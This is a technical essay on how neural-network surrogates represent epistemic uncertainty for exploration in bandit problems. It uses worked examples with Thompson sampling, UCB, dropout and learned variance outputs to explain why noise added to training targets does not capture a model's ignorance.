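# How neural-network surrogates represent epistemic uncertainty for exploration, and why noise added to the training target does not

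## What must a surrogate know about its own ignorance in order to explore?

A surrogate is a learned model that predicts the reward or objective value of options nobody has tried yet. Scientists and engineers build one when each real trial is expensive and there are far more options than they can test, as in searching for a better protein or tuning an industrial process. They train the surrogate on the results so far, use its predictions to choose the next trial, add the new result to the training data, and repeat. To guide these choices well, the surrogate must give both a prediction for every option and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is because data are limited. Neural networks predict well, but they need some addition to measure this uncertainty, and the available additions differ greatly in whether they do so.

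*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to an enzyme search. The team wanted a heat-stable protein from the microbe *Pyrobaculum arsenaticum* to catalyse a reaction it does not perform in nature, and to make mostly one of two forms of the product that are not mirror images of each other. They picked five positions in the protein's active site. Each can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives 20⁵, or 3.2 million, variants. Changing one position at a time brought no real improvement, and combining the best single changes also failed, because the effect of each mutation depended on the others.

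So they measured 216 random variants and trained five neural networks, each on a random 90% of the results. The five together served as the surrogate. To choose the next 90 variants, the program repeatedly drew one network at random and picked according to its predictions. The team measured those 90, retrained the networks, and ordered 90 more. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to 93% after measurements on about 0.01% of the possible variants. Because the laboratory campaign used only this selection rule, we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from the disagreement among the networks and how much from the accuracy of their predictions.

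### Exploring and exploiting

An agent (the person or program that chooses) can miss the best option if it is greedy, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest estimate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three actions, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The agent has tried action 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, action 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and action 3 five times with two successes. A greedy agent picks action 1 and will very likely keep picking it forever, because one more success or failure barely changes an estimate based on a thousand trials. Yet action 3 might well be better, since five trials are far too few to rule that out.

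A greedy agent can also settle on the wrong action from the start. In a second example from the same tutorial, the true success rates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the agent tries the worst action first and it succeeds twice, that action's estimated success rate rises above the 0.5 assumed for the two untried actions. Further trials move the estimate towards 0.7, which is still above 0.5, so the agent never tries the others.

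A common fix is to choose an action at random a small fraction of the time. This eventually tries everything, but it spends as many trials on action 2, which a thousand results have almost ruled out, as on action 3, the only one worth trying again. The two actions differ in how much the agent still has to learn about them, and random choice doesn't use that information.

Researchers study this conflict as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In a contextual bandit, the best action depends on the situation. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) describes the problem as a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm receives a description of the situation, selects one of *k* actions, and receives the reward for that action. It does not see what reward the other actions would have given.

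The usual score is regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best option every time. If $f(x)$ is the expected reward of option $x$ and $x^*$ is the best option, the regret of choosing $x_t$ in round $t$ is $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and cumulative regret $R_T$ is the sum over $T$ rounds. A reasonable method should at least drive the average $R_T/T$ to zero. A greedy agent stuck on the second-best option loses the same amount every round, so its average never falls to zero. The agent cannot compute its own regret because it does not know $f(x^*)$.

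Two rules dominate the literature, and both start from a posterior, the distribution over possible functions or parameters after taking the data into account.

Thompson sampling draws one function from the posterior, chooses the option that is best under that function, observes the reward, updates the posterior and repeats. William Thompson proposed it in 1933 for allocating treatments in medical trials, as *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it equivalently as choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, given everything observed so far. For the three actions above, Russo and colleagues estimate these probabilities at roughly 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The agent therefore almost never tries action 2, but it tries action 3 nearly a fifth of the time until it has learned enough to keep or drop it.

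The upper confidence bound rule, UCB, involves no random draw. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction and takes the highest sum. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, write it as

$$x_t = \arg\max_x \; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ is the posterior mean of $f(x)$ after $t-1$ rounds, $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ is its posterior standard deviation, and $\beta_t$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta_t = 0$ the rule is greedy. With the mean left out it chases uncertainty everywhere, including in regions where no good option could lie. The reasoning behind the sum is optimism, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains: few trials leave a wide interval, a wide interval has a high upper end, and so the rule tries the option. If the upper end was too hopeful,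 the trial brings it down.

Srinivas and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions with an exact formula for its posterior. They proved that with a slowly growing $\beta_t$, the cumulative regret is, with high probability, at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\gamma_T$ is the most information about $f$ that can be gained from any $T$ trials. Under many common smoothness assumptions, $\gamma_T$ grows slowly enough that the average regret approaches zero.

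Neither rule is optimal in every problem, and neither comes from dynamic programming, the standard theory of optimal sequential choice. As Riquelme and colleagues point out, both skip any action that has no chance of being best, even if trying it would reveal a lot about the others, and Thompson sampling ignores how many rounds remain. Both still usually perform well when given an accurate posterior, but neural networks have trouble producing one.

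It also matters which quantity the posterior describes. In UCB, $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ measures uncertainty about the expected reward $f(x)$ and excludes the scatter of individual rewards around it. Russo and colleagues make the same distinction for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a plausible success probability rather than a plausible success or failure.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the underlying function, and it shrinks as relevant data arrive. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, and it remains however much data the agent collects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare guessing whether a fair coin will land on heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give 50% to each answer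 in both cases, but they can look up the word in a dictionary, whereas nothing can settle the coin toss before the coin lands. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is among the papers that find this two-way split too coarse, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) adds that some ignorance can be reduced only with data from a different source. The split is still the natural place to start for exploration.

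The law of total variance makes it exact. Let $W$ stand for the unknown parameters of the model, with their posterior distribution, and let $y$ be the outcome of trying $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) \;=\; \mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid W, x)\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_W\big(\mathrm{Var}(y \mid W, x)\big).$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty about the next outcome. The first term on the right is epistemic. Each setting of the parameters implies an expected outcome at $x$, and the term measures how much these expected outcomes differ across the settings that are still plausible given the data. The second term, which is aleatoric, is the scatter of outcomes that remains when the parameters are fixed, averaged over the posterior. Thompson sampling and UCB need only the first term.

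*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) tested a learner that uses total uncertainty instead of the epistemic part alone. One task was to learn the curve $7\sin(x)$ from 750 noisy points clustered around $-4$, 0 and 4, with few in between. The noise was strongest at 0, in the middle of a cluster. Epistemic uncertainty was high in the gaps between clusters, where new points would help most, but total uncertainty failed to pick out those gaps.

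They then used each measure to choose new data for 150 rounds and scored the resulting models by log-likelihood on fresh data, where higher is better. Here they used the analogous decomposition of entropy, in which the two terms have the same roles. Choosing by the epistemic part gave $-1.79$ on the curve, against $-1.92$ for the total. On a simulated system with more complicated noise, the epistemic part scored 1.18 and the total 0.57. On a third task, where the two measures rose and fell together, the difference disappeared. These are toy problems with small networks, but they suggest that separating the terms helps when the noisy regions and the unexplored regions are in different places.

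The same separation appears in coin flips, without a neural network. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) considers an agent that has seen *n* heads and *n* tails. As *n* grows, the agent's belief about the coin's bias narrows around 0.5, but the distribution of outcomes doesn't narrow, because each flip still gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The paper uses this example to address a confusion about "distributional" reinforcement learning, which trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future rewards. That distribution is useful for other purposes, but it describes the spread of outcomes, and exploration needs the uncertainty in the agent's beliefs.

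The law of total variance puts numbers on this. Suppose the agent starts with a uniform prior, so that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *n* heads and *n* tails the variance of its belief about the bias is $1/(4(2n+3))$, and the uncertainty about the next flip divides as follows:

| Flips seen (half heads) | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
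| 2 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.239 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.25 |

The total uncertainty about the next flip stays the same, so an agent that looked only at this total could not distinguish a coin it had never flipped from one it had flipped two hundred times.

### An exact posterior, and two options to try it on

For most models the epistemic term has no exact formula. Bayesian linear regression is the main exception, and it is the standard of comparison for nearly everything that people do with networks. It assumes that each outcome is $y_i = \theta^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the option (its features), $\theta$ is an unknown list of $d$ weights, and $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Before any data, the belief about $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and variance $\lambda$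 for each weight. After the data it is Gaussian again, with covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $m$:

$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \Sigma\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \frac{1}{\lambda}\bar\theta\right).$$

Here $X$ stacks the features of all past trials, one trial per row, $y$ lists their outcomes, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket in $\Sigma$ adds up the information from the trials and the prior. Each trial increases $X^\top X$ in the directions its features cover, dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives noisy trials less weight, and $I/\lambda$ is the prior's contribution. Inverting the sum gives the uncertainty, which is smaller in directions with more information. The mean $m$ combines the data with the prior guess $\bar\theta$, weighting each by its information.

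For a new option with features $x$, the epistemic variance of its value is $x^\top \Sigma x$. The variance of its next outcome is $x^\top \Sigma x + \sigma^2$, which is the law of total variance again. The outcomes $y$ do not appear in $\Sigma$ at all. With a known noise level, the uncertainty depends on which options the agent has tried and how often, and a surprising result moves the mean without widening the posterior. (Riquelme and colleagues treat $\sigma^2$ as unknown and estimate it for each action as well, in which case the outcomes do have an influence.)

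The smallest case that shows every difficulty has two options, A and B. Each has an unknown value with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and each trial returns that value plus noise of variance 1. The options are unrelated, so trying one gives no information about the other. The agent has tried A nine times and has never tried B.

In the notation above, let A have features (1, 0), B have features (0, 1), and $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 1$. Suppose the first diagonal entry of $X^\top X$, which corresponds to A, is 9 and all other entries are 0. The posterior variance is then $1/(9+1) = 0.1$ for A and $1/(0+1) = 1$ for B. Adding the noise variance gives the next outcome a variance of 1.1 for A and 2 for B. B's total uncertainty is therefore slightly less than twice A's, although the agent's ignorance about B's value is ten times as great.

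Suppose A's nine outcomes average 0.5. Its posterior mean is then 0.45, because the prior pulls it towards 0, and B's is 0. A greedy agent chooses A every time. Thompson sampling compares a draw from N(0.45, 0.1) with a draw from N(0, 1), and B's draw is higher about one time in three. UCB with a bonus of two standard deviations, the size Yang and colleagues used in their simulations, scores A at about 1.08 and B at 2, so it tries B at once. B's variance falls with each trial, to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.25, and both rules return to A unless B turns out to be good.

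### Three tests for a measure of ignorance

No neural network has a formula like $\Sigma$ for all its weights, so we check a proposed measure of its epistemic uncertainty against three properties of the exact answer for A and B. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer apply similar tests to the methods in their paper.

**The uncertainty should shrink with repeated data.** For A it falls from 1 to 0.5 after one trial, to 0.1 after nine and to 0.01 after ninety-nine. One popular method fails this test. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and some researchers keep it running afterwards and treat the spread of the predictions as a posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved that, at a fixed dropout rate, this spread is the same whether the training set contains each observation once or a thousand times. They concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since real data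 seldom consist of exact copies, but a bandit algorithm that keeps choosing the same action comes close to that case. A less strict test is to train on increasingly large subsets of a dataset and check that the average uncertainty on a fixed test set falls, as *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) does with a standard collection of small images.

**Uncertainty should stay large away from the data.** B's variance stays at 1 however often the agent tries A. In larger models, it is harder to say what counts as "away", because options share parameters and evidence about one can legitimately bear on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that as familiar data accumulate, the posterior over a network's parameters contracts, and epistemic uncertainty at unfamiliar inputs shrinks too. That is a mistake only if the model is wrong to link the two kinds of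 input. A and B are unrelated, so any fall in B's uncertainty caused by trials of A is an error.

**Uncertainty should not grow merely because outcomes are noisy.** Noise can correctly raise uncertainty by making each trial less informative. If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, A's posterior variance after nine trials would be $1/(1 + 9/4)$, about 0.31 instead of 0.1, and 36 trials would bring it back to 0.1. B's variance would not change. A method fails when its uncertainty settles at a level set by the noise that more data cannot lower.

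*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) runs a practical version with image classifiers. It replaces between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random, then compares the percentage rise in the epistemic measure with the percentage rise in the aleatoric one. Because the number of images stays the same while each label becomes less informative, a modest epistemic rise does not prove that the measure has failed, though a rise in step with the noise would be much more worrying.

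### Why an ordinary network gives only a single prediction

Standard training searches for one setting of the weights $W$ that makes the error on the training data small. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as picking a single hypothesis from a large space of candidates. Many other settings may fit the data equally well but disagree in their predictions everywhere else. The epistemic term in the law of total variance measures this disagreement. Because standard training keeps only one setting of $W$, that term is zero by construction.

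A classifier's output probabilities do not measure how much it doesn't know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, an image classifier, misclassified with probabilities of 83% and 88%. Even a sensible-looking probability is ambiguous. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that predicts whether a random person would call a certain drawing a rabbit or a duck, and that outputs 0.5 for each. This could mean that people are divided over the drawing, or that the network has seen too few examples like it.

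A prediction about *two* people's answers to the same drawing would distinguish the two cases. If people are divided, the first answer doesn't help predict the second, and all four combinations have probability 0.25. If the drawing has one obvious reading that the network hasn't learned yet, the two answers will agree, so rabbit twice and duck twice each have probability 0.5. An ordinary network can only multiply its single predictions, which gives all four combinations probability 0.25 in both cases. The same paper proves that this limitation can ruin decisions. In some problems, a model predicts single outcomes almost perfectly, as measured by the usual training loss, but the actions based on it are no better than random guesses.

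A network can learn to output a variance with its prediction, but its training data usually contain only one outcome per input, which does not show how much of the deviation was noise. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) demonstrates this with 1,000 training inputs, each with two independent outcomes. A model trained on the pairs could separate noise from ignorance, because independent noise cannot make its two predictions correlated, so any correlation had to come from ignorance. When the same kind of model was trained on one outcome per input, its supposed epistemic uncertainty peaked exactly where the noise did. Even with pairs, the uncertainty estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate far from the training data, where exploration needs it most.

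An ordinary network trained on the nine outcomes of A will predict a value for A close to their average. It will also predict a value for B, which depends on the network's initial weights and how it happens to generalise. Neither prediction indicates that A was tried nine times and B never. Adding random numbers to A's outcomes before training, known as target noise, will make the predictions vary from one training run to the next, but it adds no information about which option the agent has never tried.

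## Why does adding noise to the training target fail to express ignorance?

At every training step, the programmer draws a fresh random number $z$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$, adds it to a recorded outcome $y$, and trains the network on $y + z$. This makes the network's predictions fluctuate during training. For the fluctuations to represent the agent's uncertainty correctly, their variance would need to be 0.1 for option A, which the agent has tried nine times, and 1 for option B, which it has never tried.

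### The best fit does not move

A network learns in small steps. Each step compares a prediction with its target and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the squared error. Over many steps the draws of $z$ average out, so what counts is the expected error. For a data point $(x_i, y_i)$ and a network $f_W$ with weights $W$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(f_W(x_i) - y_i - z)^2\big] = (f_W(x_i) - y_i)^2 - 2\,(f_W(x_i) - y_i)\,\mathbb{E}[z] + \mathbb{E}[z^2] = (f_W(x_i) - y_i)^2 + s^2.$$

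The middle term vanishes because $z$ has mean zero and is drawn fresh, so it is independent of the current weights. The last term is $s^2$ whatever the weights are. The noise therefore raises the loss of every function by the same amount, so the function that fits best without noise still fits best with it. That function predicts 0.5 for A, the average of the nine outcomes, and B does not appear in the loss.

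Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, describe adding noise of either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ to the training target as equivalent to ordinary training on a dataset that contains each point twice, once shifted up by $\delta$ and once shifted down. No function can fit such a pair better than one that passes through its midpoint, which is the original point.

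The derivation assumes that the noise is redrawn each time a data point is used. Noise drawn once per data point and then held fixed does move the best fit, and under conditions covered later it gives correct uncertainty.

### The jitter left by finite steps

Real training steps have a finite size, so the weights keep moving. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) explains that with a constant step size, the weights settle into a distribution around the best fit instead of a single point. Perhaps the width of that distribution could serve as a measure of uncertainty.

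Take a single weight $w$ that predicts A's value, and let the target at each step be A's average outcome $\bar y$ plus a fresh $z$. With step size $\eta$ the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(w - \bar y - z) = (1-\eta)\,w + \eta\,(\bar y + z).$$

Each step keeps a fraction $1-\eta$ of the old weight and mixes in a little new noise. Once the variance $v$ of the weight has stopped changing, it must satisfy $v = (1-\eta)^2 v + \eta^2 s^2$, which gives

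$$v = \frac{\eta s^2}{2-\eta}.$$

For $\eta = 0.01$ and $s^2 = 1$ this is about 0.005. The formula doesn't depend on the number of trials, so the jitter is the same after nine trials of A as after nine thousand. Halving the step size roughly halves the jitter, and reducing the step size towards zero at the end of training, as is common, removes it.

If each step instead uses one recorded outcome picked at random, the scatter of the outcomes adds to $s^2$, and this scatter does not shrink with more trials either. If each step uses all $n$ outcomes with separate noise on each, the variance becomes $\eta s^2/(n(2-\eta))$, which falls as trials accumulate but still depends on $\eta$.

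None of these variants helps with B. Training never updates B's weight, so its jitter is zero, and the agent would look most certain about the option it has never tried.

In a real network A and B share weights, so training on A also moves the prediction for B. A training step on A with a noisy target shifts the weights along the gradient of A's prediction (its derivatives with respect to the weights). This changes B's prediction only to the extent that B's gradient overlaps with A's. The noise therefore varies the predictions for options that resemble the data but not for unrelated options, even though epistemic uncertainty should be greater for the unrelated ones.

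There is a serious reply to all this. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that jitter can approximate a posterior if someone tunes the step size. They study the noise that arises when each step uses a random batch of the data, but the same algebra covers target noise. Near a minimum, the covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights satisfies

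$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{S}\,C,$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the loss, $C$ is the covariance of the noise in the gradient and $S$ is the batch size. For one weight with curvature 1 and $S = 1$, this gives $\eta s^2/2$, which matches the formula above when steps are small. They then derive the step size that brings the jitter closest to the posterior, and it is proportional to the batch size divided by the size of the dataset.

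For option A with $s^2 = 1$, the jitter's variance $\eta s^2/(2-\eta)$ equals the true posterior variance $1/(n+1)$ when the step size is $\eta = 2/(n+2)$. This step size is 0.18 after nine trials and 0.02 after ninety-nine. So the jitter has the right size if the programmer counts the trials and sets the step size from the count, but then all the information about ignorance comes from the count and the noise adds none.

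B is still a problem. Mandt and colleagues point out that there is no jitter in directions without gradient noise. They assume there are no such directions, and mention that adding a little noise to the gradient in every direction would ensure this.

Noise added directly to the weights can work. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed in 2011, includes the prior in the loss and adds a random number to every weight at every step. The prior pulls B's weight towards zero while the noise spreads it out, so its variance settles near the prior variance. In the version that Mandt and colleagues analyse, with a step size of 0.01 and all the data used in each step, the variance is 0.103 for A and 1.003 for B, compared with exact values of 0.1 and 1. Target noise cannot do this for B, because B has no data and so no target to add noise to.

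### Fresh noise makes networks more alike

The argument about the best fit is incomplete. Many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the expected loss is the same for all of them, but fresh noise affects which one training reaches.

Blanc and colleagues prove that training with fresh target noise behaves, near a perfect fit, as if the loss contained an extra penalty:

$$\mathrm{reg}(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_W f_W(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

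This penalty is the average squared sensitivity of the training predictions to the weights. Training first fits the data and then, much more slowly, drifts among the perfect fits towards those with a small penalty. In one experiment, small networks were trained on twelve points in a plane. Without noise, five random sets of starting weights led to five clearly different curves through all twelve points. With noise, ten sets led to simple curves that hardly depended on the starting weights. The effect needs more than one layer of trainable weights, so it does not appear in the single-weight calculation above.

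This makes matters worse for our purposes, because target noise removed the disagreement among the five curves. They had agreed at the data points and disagreed between them, which was at least a rough sign of where the data did not determine the function.

Later work supports the view that fresh target noise acts as a regulariser, which steers training towards simpler or more stable solutions. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that the noise adds a penalty on sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply. The penalty's strength depends on the step size, noise level and batch size. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that the noise first shrinks the weights of a two-layer linear network. This moves the network out of a regime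 in which its weights barely change from their starting values, and the weights then align with the true solution.

Adding noise to the training target can be useful when the goal is better predictions. When Zhang and colleagues randomly changed between 5% and 20% of the labels at each step while training an image classifier, its accuracy on new images rose by about 1.5%.

### A second output for the variance

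A network can also have a second output, $\hat\sigma(x)$, trained to predict how large the errors are. David Nix and Andreas Weigend introduced this design in 1994, and Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, examine it under the name "aleatoric neural network". The loss for one data point is

$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\,\hat\sigma(x)^2} + \ln \hat\sigma(x).$$

The fraction raises the loss when $\hat\sigma$ is small and the error is large, and the logarithm raises the loss as $\hat\sigma$ grows, whatever the error. If $m$ is the average squared error at $x$, setting the derivative with respect to $\hat\sigma$ to zero gives $-m/\hat\sigma^3 + 1/\hat\sigma = 0$, so the second output learns the average squared error, $\hat\sigma^2 = m$.

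With target noise, that error has two parts: the scatter of A's outcomes, with variance $\sigma^2 = 1$, and the added noise, with variance $s^2 = 1$. The output therefore approaches 2 as data accumulate. It gets there from below, because a few outcomes lie closer to their own average than to the true value. With $n$ outcomes the expected result is $\sigma^2(n-1)/n + s^2$. The learned variance thus rises with more data, while the agent's ignorance falls:

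| Trials of the option | Exact epistemic variance | Jitter ($\eta = 0.01$) | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (option B) | 1 | 0 | undetermined |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.89 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.99 |

The programmer knows $s^2$ and could subtract it, leaving an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty $\sigma^2$, which the network could have learned without any added noise.

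The loss contains no term for B, so the learned variance there is as arbitrary as the predicted value. Heiss and colleagues, who call using this second output as epistemic uncertainty "an extremely bad idea", tested it on a standard one-dimensional curve with noise-free data. The output correctly estimated the noise as about zero, but it also stayed near zero in a region with no training points, where the predictions were far from the truth. Because the output was almost constant, multiplying it by five made the error bands too wide at the training points and still left the bands far too narrow away from those points. A UCB search on this curve would keep returning to a point it had already measured.

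NOMU also has a second output, but trains it with a different loss. One term pushes the output towards zero at the training points, and another pushes it up across the whole input space, including regions without data. The uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data. NOMU imposes this behaviour directly instead of deriving it from a posterior, and it is designed for problems with almost no noise. Still, its loss rewards high uncertainty at B, which target noise never does.

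### A random output trained on a random target

For fixed weights, the networks so far give fixed outputs. Suppose instead that a network's output is itself random, and that training can adjust its spread. In their paper on prior functions, Osband and colleagues prove that squared error trains such a network to reduce that spread, even when the target is random.

Let the target $Y$ have mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$, and let the output $X$ have mean $a$ and variance $b$, both of which training can choose. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, then

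$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - Y)^2\big] = (a - \mu_Y)^2 + b + \sigma_Y^2.$$

The loss is minimized at $a = \mu_Y$ and $b = 0$, so the trained output has no spread, however uncertain the target is. The target's variance only adds a constant to the loss, as $s^2$ did in the first derivation, whereas any spread in the output increases the loss.

The result matters most in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a sequence of actions and the training target is often itself an estimate. Suppose one situation always leads to another, with no reward on the way. Both then have the same value, so an agent that is unsure about the later value should be equally unsure about the earlier one. But training the earlier value on independent draws of the later one makes the agent certain about the earlier value. According to Osband and colleagues, most reinforcement learning methods of this type used exactly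 this loss at the time.

They concede that the lemma may be little more than an argument against squared error, and they suggest training the output to match the target's whole distribution. That would not be enough with target noise, because a network that matched the distribution of $y + z$ perfectly would have a variance of $\sigma^2 + s^2$ at A, the same wrong value that the second output gives.

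The collapse happens because $X$ and $Y$ are independent. If they can vary together, the expected loss gains a term $-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$, and an output that matches the target in every draw has zero loss and keeps the target's full spread. Training several models, each on its own frozen version of the targets, creates this dependence.

### Dropout and the reply of tuning it

Dropout puts the randomness inside the network by switching off random units. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that training with dropout approximately fits the distribution of randomly thinned networks to the posterior of a related Gaussian process model. Users can measure the spread of predictions from any network already trained with dropout, which helps explain the method's popularity.

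The lemma by Osband and colleagues that copying the dataset leaves dropout's spread unchanged has a short proof. Training minimises the average loss over data points and over patterns of switched-off units, plus a penalty on large weights. Copying every data point a thousand times does not change this average, so the best weights stay the same. The spread depends only on these weights and the dropout rate, which the programmer chose beforehand, so it does not change either.

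One might object that the penalty should depend on the amount of data. In the derivation by Gal and Ghahramani its strength is inversely proportional to the number of data points, so copying the data would weaken it and change the weights. A small example from the appendix of Osband and colleagues shows why this does not solve the problem. A network estimates a single average by adding up $d$ weights, each of which stays on with probability $p$. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation of its predictions then satisfy

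$$\text{standard deviation} = \mu\,\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}.$$

With $d = 100$ and $p = 0.5$, the standard deviation is always 10% of the prediction. Weakening the penalty changes both by the same factor. An option predicted at 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.05 whether it has been tried nine times or nine million, and an option predicted at 1 gets 0.1. If B had its own weights in such a model, the penalty would shrink them to zero because no data would counteract it, so B's prediction and uncertainty would both be zero.

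Dropout has similar problems in larger networks. Osband and colleagues found that its spread did not shrink as they added data to a network with two hidden layers. Heiss and colleagues describe its error bands as tubes that do not narrow at the training points. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) reports that dropout's uncertainty was nearly uniform across inputs, whereas a Gaussian process became less certain between and beyond the data. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) attributes part of the problem to dropout drawing the pattern of switched-off units from a fixed prior distribution, which the data never update.

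Gal and Ghahramani found evidence on the other side when they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the data. An ordinary network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was also absurd, but the spread was wide enough to show the user that it was unreliable. The link between spread and prediction size may explain part of this success. The dropout network used units whose output can grow without limit, so its predictions and their spread could both grow outside the data. For a network whose units level off, Gal and Ghahramani drew the uncertainty bands at eight standard deviations to make them visible.

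The best defence of dropout is that its rate can be tuned. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy" when the goal is to represent uncertainty, and that the rate must fall to zero as data accumulate. Their method learns the rate along with the weights. The loss includes a term that favours a rate of 0.5 but has less influence as the dataset grows.

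They tested it on a straight line with noise of variance 1, using between 10 and 10,000 data points. As the data increased, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty shrank, as it should. For Bayesian linear regression, a thousand times as much data reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 32. In the adding-up example above, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves it. This comparison is rough because a deep network has other ways to reduce its spread, but it suggests that the rate alone adapts slowly. Osband and colleagues also note that tuning improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact posterior. The method also learns only one rate per layer, so A and B share the same rates even though the agent has tried one of them nine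 times and the other never.

### Where the added noise goes

The law of total variance shows where target noise ends up. Because $z$ is independent of everything else, the variance of a noisy target is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y + z \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}(y \mid W, x)\big) + \Big[\mathbb{E}_W\big(\mathrm{Var}(y \mid W, x)\big) + s^2\Big].$$

The added noise variance $s^2$ goes entirely into the aleatoric term and leaves the epistemic term unchanged. Adding fresh noise to A's outcomes makes A's results more scattered, but it doesn't change which values remain possible for B. The functions that fit the data can still disagree about B as widely as the prior allows.

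## What goes wrong in exploration when noise is mistaken for ignorance?

In another version of this example, the agent has tried option A 10,000 times and has never tried option B. A's outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, while B's have a standard deviation of only 0.1. Each option's value again has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging 10,000 outcomes divides the standard deviation of the noise by 100, so the agent knows A's value to within about 0.1.

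| | A | B, untried | B after one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (standard deviation) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total standard deviation | 10 | 1 | 0.14 |

Suppose both options have an estimated value of 0, and the bonus in UCB is two standard deviations of total uncertainty. A then scores about 20 and B about 2, so the agent chooses A. The outcome barely changes A's score, because the noise remains however often the agent tries A, so the agent keeps choosing it. If A's true value is 0 and B's is 1, the agent never learns that B is better and earns 1 less per round on average than it would from B.

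With a bonus of two epistemic standard deviations, A scores 0.2 and B scores 2, so the agent tries B. That one trial reduces B's posterior variance to $1/(1 + 1/0.01) = 1/101$. A's posterior variance after 10,000 trials is $1/(1 + 10{,}000/100)$, also 1/101, so the agent has learned as much about B from one trial as about A from 10,000.

Thompson sampling fails in a similar way if the agent draws a possible *outcome* for each option instead of a possible value. Even after learning that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, the agent still draws a higher outcome for A than for B, and therefore chooses A, about 46% of the time.

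The damage is greatest when the options have different amounts of noise, as in the toy tests where Depeweg and colleagues found that total uncertainty missed the gaps in the data. But equal noise can also do harm. If both options had noise of 10, their total standard deviations would be 10.00 and 10.05. B's bonus would exceed A's by only 0.1, so an estimated lead of 0.1 for A would be enough to keep the agent from ever trying B.

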